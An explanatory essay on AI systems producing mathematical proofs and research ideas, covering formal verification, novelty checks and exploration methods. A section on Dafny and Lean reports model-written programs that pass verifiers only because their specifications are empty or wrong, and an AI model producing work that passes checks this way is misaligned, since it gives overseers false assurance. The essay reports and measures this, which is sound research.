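**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. On a square grid with spacing 1, each interior point has four others at distance 1. With spacing 1/5 it has 12, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$ allows diagonal steps of length 1. Finer grids do better, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better than grids. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

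The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014, which means the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles whenever $n$ grows by a factor of about $3\times10^{21}$. In Erdős's grids, each doubling requires $n$ to grow by a larger factor than the one before. The new construction replaces the grid with points from more complicated number systems, which contain many more steps of length 1.

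The model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to check it. Nine outside mathematicians checked it and published their own version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). They also improved the proof. The model's proof controlled how a large number of primes behave in its number systems, and Sawin saw that controlling one prime was enough. *Remarks* calls the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

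The nine mathematicians also gave opinions on the proof's worth, which a proof checker can't do. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, another of the nine, who called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

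The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse, in any number of dimensions. For example, the map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$ has a determinant of 1 everywhere, which means that it preserves area near every point, and its inverse sends $(u,v)$ to $(u-v^2,\,v)$. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that has a nonzero constant determinant but no polynomial inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that the AI system Claude Fable did work leading to the map.

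Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would be very unlikely to find it. One can verify it by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse. *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of code that verify the map. Ramos and his co-authors checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

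The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges in the shortest path between its two farthest corners. A cube has six sides, three dimensions and a diameter of 3. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but this left open the weaker polynomial conjecture, which says that some polynomial in those two numbers limits the diameter. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration that tried to settle the weaker conjecture in 2010. In November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of it by one of its models.

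In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts believes the result because of its Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. Trusting the result on the model's confidence alone would have been reckless, because ChatGPT 5.6 badly overestimated its chances on open problems in geometry.

### How much the models filtered their own attempts

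FunSearch's evaluator scores every draft, so the cap set result reveals very little about the model's judgement. The unit distance proof reveals more. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and had no added system for searching through proof strategies. If so, the model had to choose between approaches as it reasoned, with no evaluator to score each idea.

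Part of that reasoning is public. In one passage, the model wrote that examples built from algebraic numbers might need numbers of enormous degree, a measure of their complexity. It then raised the possibility that this was "a source of possible counterexamples" and singled out number fields, the systems it eventually used, for closer study. Most experts believed the conjecture at the time. This looks like the ability to recognize promising ideas, which a workable search needs. But it is one passage from a successful attempt, and the model may have written just as hopefully about ideas that failed.

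It is much harder to tell how good the model is at rejecting its own bad proofs. OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't give the number of problems or describe what the model produced for any except the unit distance problem. OpenAI also studied how often its models solve that problem with different amounts of computation, but only after verifying the first proof.

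The same gap affects a much larger release in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 research problems. OpenAI published hundreds of the results, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). People are therefore less likely to have steered the model towards each answer, but a single agent can still discard many of its own drafts or run programs to test them.

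*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Evidently OpenAI doesn't treat the model's own approval of a result as a substitute for checking it in Lean.

The most useful figure would be the share of proofs the model presented as finished that turned out to be wrong. Without it, we can't tell from hundreds of correct results whether the model filters its work well or presents a proof for everything and leaves the sorting to others. Even less is known about the Hirsch result. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions or the amount of human steering, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

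### Proving the wrong thing

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement can differ from the intended one. Some of Lean's conventions make the difference easy to miss. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 up). A statement that uses subtraction carelessly may therefore be true in Lean for reasons unrelated to the original problem. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the assumptions contradict each other.

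Errors in the formal statement of a famous conjecture are easier to catch because many people know what the statement should be. Ordinary software has no such well-known statement, and the model often writes the specification as well as the program. *VERINA* (2025), a set of tests for programs written in Lean, includes a typical mistake in which a model required a number $k$ to be less than the count of distinct items in a list, when it could also equal that count. A proof based on this condition would leave the case where $k$ equals the count unchecked.

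Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured a more basic version of the problem. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, by following an earlier team's method. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its only "ensures" clause requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 would pass the verifier, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

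On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those contained no ensures clause, so the verifier had confirmed properties such as whether the program would finish running, without any general statement of what it should return. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to the separate specification. The 1.9% figure is a little harsh, since a clause can be good without referring to another file and the earlier team never asked for one in its prompt, but the 94.7% figure is harder to discount.

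Vempaty's team also built a system that rejects any program without such a reference. Its verified programs still failed hidden tests 11% of the time on one set of problems and 15% on another. The verifier in these experiments is outside the model, but it checks programs against a specification that the model wrote. If the model gets the task wrong, the same error can appear in both the program and the specification, and the proof will still succeed.

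One remedy is to use a standard set by people. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, an automatic process turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. A fuzz test could never establish this by trying every input, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 100 million digits. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

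The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the property in the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes that property as a normal exit with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. A library that decompressed every file into an empty one would have this property, unless its fuzz test checked the contents. The proofs also cover programs compiled for RISC-V chips and run in a model of Linux, while most phones and servers use other chips.

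Claude could prove more when people had already written a fuller specification. In the same project, according to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to the published standard. The proof rules out the library that returns empty files.

A correct proof of the intended statement can still have little practical value. The Hirsch question interested people partly because of the simplex method, a widely used way of solving optimisation problems whose textbook version moves along the edges of a polytope. Huiberts points out that the smallest polytope in the new construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and that real programs use tricks the textbook version leaves out. One trick is to shift the sides of the polytope slightly, which Huiberts and co-authors had already shown makes the method run in polynomial time. Kalai, who had worked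 on the question for years, was especially happy to see it settled. Lean can't determine whether a theorem should be valued for its practical use or for settling an open question.

### When the check is slow or missing

Experiments are also outside checks, but each one takes time and money. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a protein design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. That is a lot for a laboratory but very few compared with what a system like FunSearch can check, so the model's own judgement matters more here. Even a judge too weak to be useful on its own can be valuable for choosing what to send to a reliable one. Suppose one design in 100 works and a laboratory can test 20. Picking at random gives an 18% chance of at least one success. If the model first filters the designs with the same accuracy as the better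 judge described earlier, about 4% of the remaining designs work, and the chance rises to 55%.

Many tasks have no reliable check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

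Mathematics offers some support for this view. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to improve the citations, exposition and presentation of its future papers. So the writing was weaker than the proofs, and no program can verify that exposition is good.

Rejected papers are evidence of a gap, but a single round of rejections can't show that the gap is growing. That would take the same kind of test at two dates, preferably with graded scores, since agents could improve a lot and still fall short of acceptance. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which should help settle the question.

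The unit distance proof is some evidence against a sharp divide. No program scored it, and mathematicians praised its ideas as well as its correctness. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, took it as evidence that AI models can have original and ingenious ideas. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of prose to check, so we can't infer much from this about essays or business plans.

Tasks can also move from one kind to the other. It became possible to prove that software was crash-free for those 123 libraries once somebody had turned their tests into specifications, and DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from experts' scores how to grade written proofs. Both depended on people who could say fairly precisely what a good result was. If experts disagree about that, as they do about what makes mathematics good, more computing power won't produce a checker.

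## Can a model tell whether its ideas are new?

As with proofs, whether an idea is new depends on which earlier ideas we compare it with. One way to write this down is to take a reference set $R$ of earlier ideas and a measure $s$ of how similar two ideas are. An idea $x$ is new relative to $R$ if even its closest match falls below some threshold $t$:

$$\max_{r\in R} s(x,r) < t$$

Somebody has to choose $R$, $s$ and $t$. Adding ideas to $R$ can make $x$ less new but never newer, so a proof can stop being new without changing.

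In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden calls an idea psychologically new if the person who has it never had it before, and historically new if nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden's definition of historical newness includes the words "so far as we know", since nobody can inspect every idea that anyone ever had.

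Programs have long produced both rediscoveries and new ideas. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) mentions programs that rediscovered centuries-old scientific laws, and one that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent.

Even psychological newness is hard to establish for a language model. The girl had never read *Macbeth*, but a model has almost certainly been trained on it. Boden would hesitate to credit the girl if an adult had discussed related ideas with her beforehand, and a model's training text contains a great deal of such discussion. Someone would have to search all of that text to show that an idea was new to the model.

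### What a model can remember

A model can't confirm from memory that an idea is new, because it recalls obscure text poorly and has no information about work that appeared after its training data ended, unless someone provides it. If the model correctly recalls an earlier paper with the same idea, the idea is old, but failing to recall one is very weak evidence that the idea is new.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how little. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 research papers as new-looking proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the copying. The models worked from memory, with a search engine for papers, or with the source paper in front of them. These are the shares of copies they detected:

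| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| With search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Given the source | 88.8% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o's memory score may be better only because it wrote the disguises. The test also contained only copies, so a detector that called every proposal a copy would have scored 100%.

Suppose 24 of 100 proposals are copies and a model never flags an original one as a copy. If it catches 32.7% of the copies from memory, about 16 remain among the 92 proposals it passes, so a passed proposal has an 18% chance of being a copy. At Claude's catch rate of 1.3%, the chance stays at 24%. With search, the catch rate is 68.5% and the chance drops to 9%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may catch more copies from memory.

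### Unlikely outputs and new ideas

Instead of checking an output against memory, a program could call it new if the model gives it a low likelihood, but that test would also accept noise. There are about $3\times10^{42}$ strings of 30 letters, so a random one is almost certainly new in Boden's historical sense, though worthless. Boden likewise argues that a computer can combine ideas endlessly, but a combination is worth having only if its parts have some intelligible link, as sleep and mending do.

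Because likelihood depends on wording, an old idea in strange vocabulary also looks unlikely. New results can be predictable, too. A model that has learned a theorem could give a high likelihood to an easy consequence of it that nobody has written down. This helps explain why raising the temperature made stories seem only slightly more novel.

### Rewarding unfamiliar situations

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, needed a better measure for games in which points are rare. A program that acts at random may never score and so never learn what to do. One remedy is to give the program, or agent, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a small game, the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a situation, which is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. But in a video game the same picture rarely appears twice, so nearly every count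 would be 1.

Another option is to train a network to predict what the agent will see next and give the agent a bonus that grows with the prediction error, since predictions should be worse in unfamiliar places. But an agent that finds a television showing static can collect the bonus forever by watching it, because no amount of experience makes static predictable. This is known as the noisy TV problem, and it also arises with coin tosses. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 however many tosses the agent has seen.

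Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the network something else to predict. A target network $f$, with random parameters that never change, turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the pictures the agent has seen. The bonus is the error that remains:

$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

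Suppose a picture is just two numbers and the target computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$. The second network starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only on pictures in which $x_2$ is 0. Its first weight becomes 3, but its second stays at 0. For the picture (2, 0) it correctly predicts 6, so the bonus is 0. For the picture (0, 2) it predicts 0 when the target gives 10, so the bonus is 100.

Under this scheme, the coin stops earning the agent a bonus after enough tosses, because the agent has seen many heads and tails and the target always gives the same output for the same picture. Static is harder because every frame is different. The bonus for watching it shrinks only to the extent that what the agent learns from some frames carries over to others.

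The network can also generalise too well to pictures it hasn't seen. In the two-number example, a few pictures with other values of $x_2$ would teach the network the 5 as well, and the bonus would then be 0 for every possible picture. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a network on many handwritten zeros and varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was higher when it had trained on fewer examples of that digit, so ordinary training doesn't generalise that far.

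The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms. The best earlier methods that had no demonstrations or special access to the game found about half of them, while Burda's best agent using this method often found 22. An agent rewarded only with the bonus, and not for scoring points, still consistently found more than half.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks, the expected error equals the variance in the outputs of many separately trained networks given the same picture. The bonus therefore tracks how little a network has learned about inputs of this kind. This is close to Boden's psychological newness, with the agent's own experience as the reference set.

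The novelty bonus does not measure value. In one game it jumped when the agent first handled a torch, but it also jumped when the agent lost a life. Seeking novelty works in *Montezuma's Revenge* because unfamiliar rooms tend to contain keys and treasure.

### Asking a model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that formulas for interestingness keep failing because programs find trivial ways to score well on them. For example, an agent can always do something new by rearranging the silverware slightly differently every day. The paper proposes using a language model to judge interestingness instead, since its training text is full of people describing what they find interesting or boring.

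They tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for it. They told GPT-3 which tasks the agent already did well, and GPT-3 predicted which others people would find interesting to learn next. A program then made the agent a thousand times less likely to practise the tasks GPT-3 labelled boring. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

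| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By the agent's recent progress | 55 | 9 |
| By recent progress and GPT-3's verdict | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's judgments helped a lot, even with the boring tasks. They worked almost as well as a perfect judge's, but "perfect" meant agreeing with the researchers' own list, and most people would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is hardly different from collecting one. The experiment shows that a model trained to predict text can apply an obvious human standard that nobody wrote as a formula. It doesn't show whether the model can do the same for research ideas, on which experts disagree.

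In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) extended the system so that a model invents the tasks and writes the code for them. A program keeps an archive of earlier tasks, retrieves the ones most similar to each new proposal, and shows them to a model, which decides whether the proposal is interestingly different. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. The archive means the model doesn't have to rely on memory. But it contains every task the system has tried, while the scientific literature is not a complete record of what researchers have tried.

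### Experts compare ideas from people and models

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a model's research ideas with those of experts. They paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the system ranked these in a tournament. Another model rewrote all the ideas, human and generated, in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts reviewed them blind.

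On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the people's ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three different tests. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but this could easily be due to chance. The people may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

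Si and colleagues also tested whether models could judge the ideas. They asked five model-based judges to tell the quarter of ideas with the best average review scores from the quarter with the worst. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges scored between 43.3% and 53.3%. With fewer than 80 ideas in the comparison, none of them did clearly better or worse than guessing. Expert human reviewers, tested against one another in a similar way, scored only 56.1%.

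The best of the five was the ranker that had chosen the model's ideas for the study. In an earlier test on pairs of conference submissions, it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. Some of those papers may have been in its training data, and finished research may also be easier to judge, even when rewritten as a proposal. The reviewers of the original papers agreed with one another 71.9% of the time.

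Newer models still don't match experts at judging novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models with human experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' written reasons closely resembled the experts', but their verdicts on novelty differed significantly, even for leading reasoning models. Much of a reviewer's explanation would fit many proposals, which makes it easy to imitate, so a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers also give less weight to novelty than experts do, and too much to technical validity.

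### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, assigned ideas from the first study at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of ten before and after:

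| | People's ideas, before | After | Model's ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on every measure. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't explain the difference, because it would have lowered both groups' scores.

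The lower effectiveness scores are easy to explain, because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work and the second group could see the results. The lower novelty scores are harder to explain, since the methods stayed the same. A finished paper has to compare its method with existing ones, which may make similarities more obvious, and an impressive name may sound less original once code shows what it refers to. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished papers considered more factors in general.

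In the second study, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared once the ideas were carried out, but people didn't pull ahead. The two groups' scores differed by less than 0.2 points, well within chance. Both studies cover only ideas about how to prompt language models, all small enough to try in three months.

### Old methods under new names

Gupta and Pruthi suspected that some of these ideas were not new. They asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 model-written research documents was copied and to look for the source. Thirty-six were proposals newly generated by Si's system. The other 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to show what their systems could do, including ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist.

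The experts judged that 18 of the 50 either matched an earlier method step by step or took a large part of their method from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in the other six cases.

One confirmed case was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which Si's team had published as an example. Its method matches, point by point, the method in a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty. For example, the proposal uses the term "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. The reviewers in Si's study had not noticed the match.

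It is hard to say how bad 24% is, because Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask anyone to search for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way. Experts who assume copying may also be too quick to see it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered the experts' score by at least two points out of five. But the experts had limited time and knowledge, so they probably missed some copies.

Si's system checked for copying by searching for similar papers and having Claude compare each proposal with the ten closest, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. The test on deliberate copies suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right paper. In that test, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a specialised academic search system, each caught none of the 36 copies they were given.

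### Ten "unsolved" problems

An episode in October 2025 shows how easily a claim that something is new relative to one reference set can be mistaken for a claim about another. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Paul Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. By 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. But a problem can stay marked as open after someone has solved it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier.

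eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the sequence of events. On October 12, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search, because it had "solved" problem 339 by finding a solution from 20 years before. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

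Bloom's website did list the problems as open, but Weil's post was wrong to call them "previously unsolved", because the solutions were already in the literature. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, and The Decoder reports that Weil deleted it.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, blames the model for presenting answers from the internet as its own. That seems unfair, at least for problem 339, where Bubeck's post credited the model with finding that the problem was already solved. The model had done a good novelty check on that problem, turning up a paper that the keeper of the list had missed, but people described the results wrongly.

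A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, and mathematicians still rely on experts then. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 in 2026, Tao said the work revealed a connection between two areas of mathematics that nobody had described before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Tao was also judging from memory, but he knows the field well and has followed it up to the present.

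### How often novelty checks err in 2026

Systems that generate and test research ideas automatically usually include a novelty check to decide which ideas go further. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, using papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference that all appeared after March 2026. Most of the checks used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Its training data ended in January, so the papers couldn't have been in it. The same model rewrote each paper as a proposal at four levels of disguise, producing 380 proposals.

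Each check received a proposal and a list of up to 20 earlier papers. It should have rejected the proposal when the list included the source paper and accepted the same text when the source was missing. This directly tests whether the verdict depends on the list.

Liu and colleagues also tested the checks on 400 model-generated ideas that matched nothing in a larger list of earlier work but contained at least one contribution that researchers later published. A good check should accept these. The table gives the share of ideas rejected by each check, including ClaimNov, which Liu's team designed.

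| Check | Copies, source listed | Same copies, source missing | Ideas researchers later published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| Si's check | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 99% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

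Most existing checks are poor. Si's check caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including almost all the ideas that researchers later published. Two others accepted nearly everything, although one of them, ScholarEval, normally gives scores rather than verdicts, so Liu's team had to choose the cut-off.

Si's check rejected 96% of new ideas here, which is odd because it had removed only 1% of proposals in its original system. The judge here was a different model, and the lists consisted of closely related papers. The check also compares each proposal with ten papers and rejects it if any one matches, so its results are very sensitive to the judge's strictness. If errors are independent, a judge that wrongly sees a match in 0.1% of comparisons rejects 1% of new ideas, and one that does so in 27.5% of comparisons rejects 96%.

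CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did much better. The difference between them on this test was not statistically significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for proposals that shared a source. Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals, which could have biased the results.

The bigger limitation is that no check had to search for the source, which was always among the 20 papers on the list. If the models recognised a source equally well whether they were given it or found it by searching, Gupta and Pruthi's figures imply that search found the source about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. At those rates, a check that recognises 97% of sources would catch only 56% to 75% of copies. Search has probably improved since, as the Erdős problems suggest, but Liu's results can't show by how much.

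### Which part is new?

Most good papers combine something new with a lot that isn't, so a single verdict on a whole proposal can mislead. ClaimNov therefore splits a proposal into two or three claims. For each claim it retrieves the most similar claims from earlier papers, and a model rates how fully each one covers it, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for complete. With the ratings sorted from highest to lowest as $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$, the claim's novelty is

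$$\nu = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.5^{\,i-1} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.5^{\,i-1}}$$

Suppose one earlier paper covers a claim completely and two others share only its topic, for a rating of 0.25 each. The weighted average is (1 + 0.125 + 0.0625)/1.75, or 0.68, so the claim gets a novelty of 0.32. This is strange, because one complete match is enough to show that a claim is old. A stronger model then reads all the matches and gives the final verdict. Without that model, the system caught 349 of the 380 copies instead of 367.

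The opposite rule, which rejects a proposal if any central claim is old, did worse. It caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published.

Liu and colleagues then took 100 new ideas and added one contribution from an existing paper to each. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these mixed ideas, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. But it ranked the source of the added contribution as the closest match in only 25 cases, while an ordinary keyword search did so in 74. ClaimNov is much better at deciding whether a mixed idea is worth keeping than at identifying which earlier paper the researcher should cite.

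Other checks in use have similar weaknesses. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes one that compares ideas with retrieved papers. This check agreed with experts on 81% of 32 ideas, but on a larger set of 93, its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.384, almost the same as the small model GPT-5 Mini's scores.

*LigBench* (2026) scores novelty as a weighted average of a model's own estimate (0.3) and a measure of how much the idea differs from retrieved papers (0.7). Suppose a proposal copies a paper in completely different words. The difference score might be 0.8, while the model correctly identifies the copy and gives 0.1. The combined score is then 0.59, so the model's correct estimate has little effect.

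*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) argues that novelty depends on time and on a community's standards, and that ideas that merely sound original can get high automated scores. ClaimNov has such standards built in. When it combines a proposal's claims into one score, a new problem counts four times as much as a new dataset or other resource. Liu's team chose these weights for AI research, and a field where a good dataset is a major achievement would need different ones.

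## Does training knowledge limit the range of solutions a model can generate?

Novelty checks apply to ideas that a model has already proposed, so they can't reveal which ideas it would never propose. Everything a model knows comes from its training and its prompt, which suggests a limit on the ideas it can propose. A theorem supports this expectation, but it rules out less than one might think.

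### What the information argument rules out

Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ everything that has reached the model (training text, rewards and prompt) and $Y$ the model's output. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ measures, in bits, how much $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. If $Y$ depends on $W$ only through $D$, the data processing inequality mentioned earlier says that

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;D)$$

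Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, and the only record in the training data comes from a witness who is right nine times in ten. The record carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1 bit. The model can't increase this by reasoning or sampling, so it can't name the result with better than 90% accuracy. If the data contain no record of the toss, it can only guess.

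The inequality matters a lot for birthdays and laboratory measurements, but much less for mathematics. A theorem follows entirely from its axioms, so the axioms already contain all the information in it. But as with the factors of 8,051, having the information isn't the same as having worked out the answer. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, long after mathematicians had the axioms they needed.

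Reward training also adds to $D$. Suppose a model has to guess a password of 20 random bits that its training text doesn't help it predict. Rewarding the right guess would eventually teach it the password. This would be slow, because each guess has about a one in a million chance of being right, and finding out whether it was right provides only about 0.00002 bits on average. An attempt at a problem that the model solves half the time provides a full bit. So rewards can teach a model things it couldn't learn from its training text, but they provide very little information per attempt on problems it almost never solves.

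### "Possible" depends on the number of attempts

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model could in principle write any finite text, including any proof. But most correct solutions that a model doesn't favour are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them. Even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a particular 300-token proof, though with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the chance per attempt is 1 in $10^{1200}$.

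The useful question is therefore what a model produces within a realistic number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 3. Of the 120 ways to select three answers, 56 include neither correct one, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53. A simpler method gives $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 0.49, but it underestimates pass@k on average. Averaging pass@k over a set of problems gives the model's coverage, which is the expected share of problems it solves within $k$ attempts.

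A model can become more likely to solve problems on its first attempt and still lose coverage, the share of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time but never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's coverage | Trained model's coverage |
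|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who will read only one answer, but the base model is better for a program that can check every answer in Lean and allow at least seven attempts.

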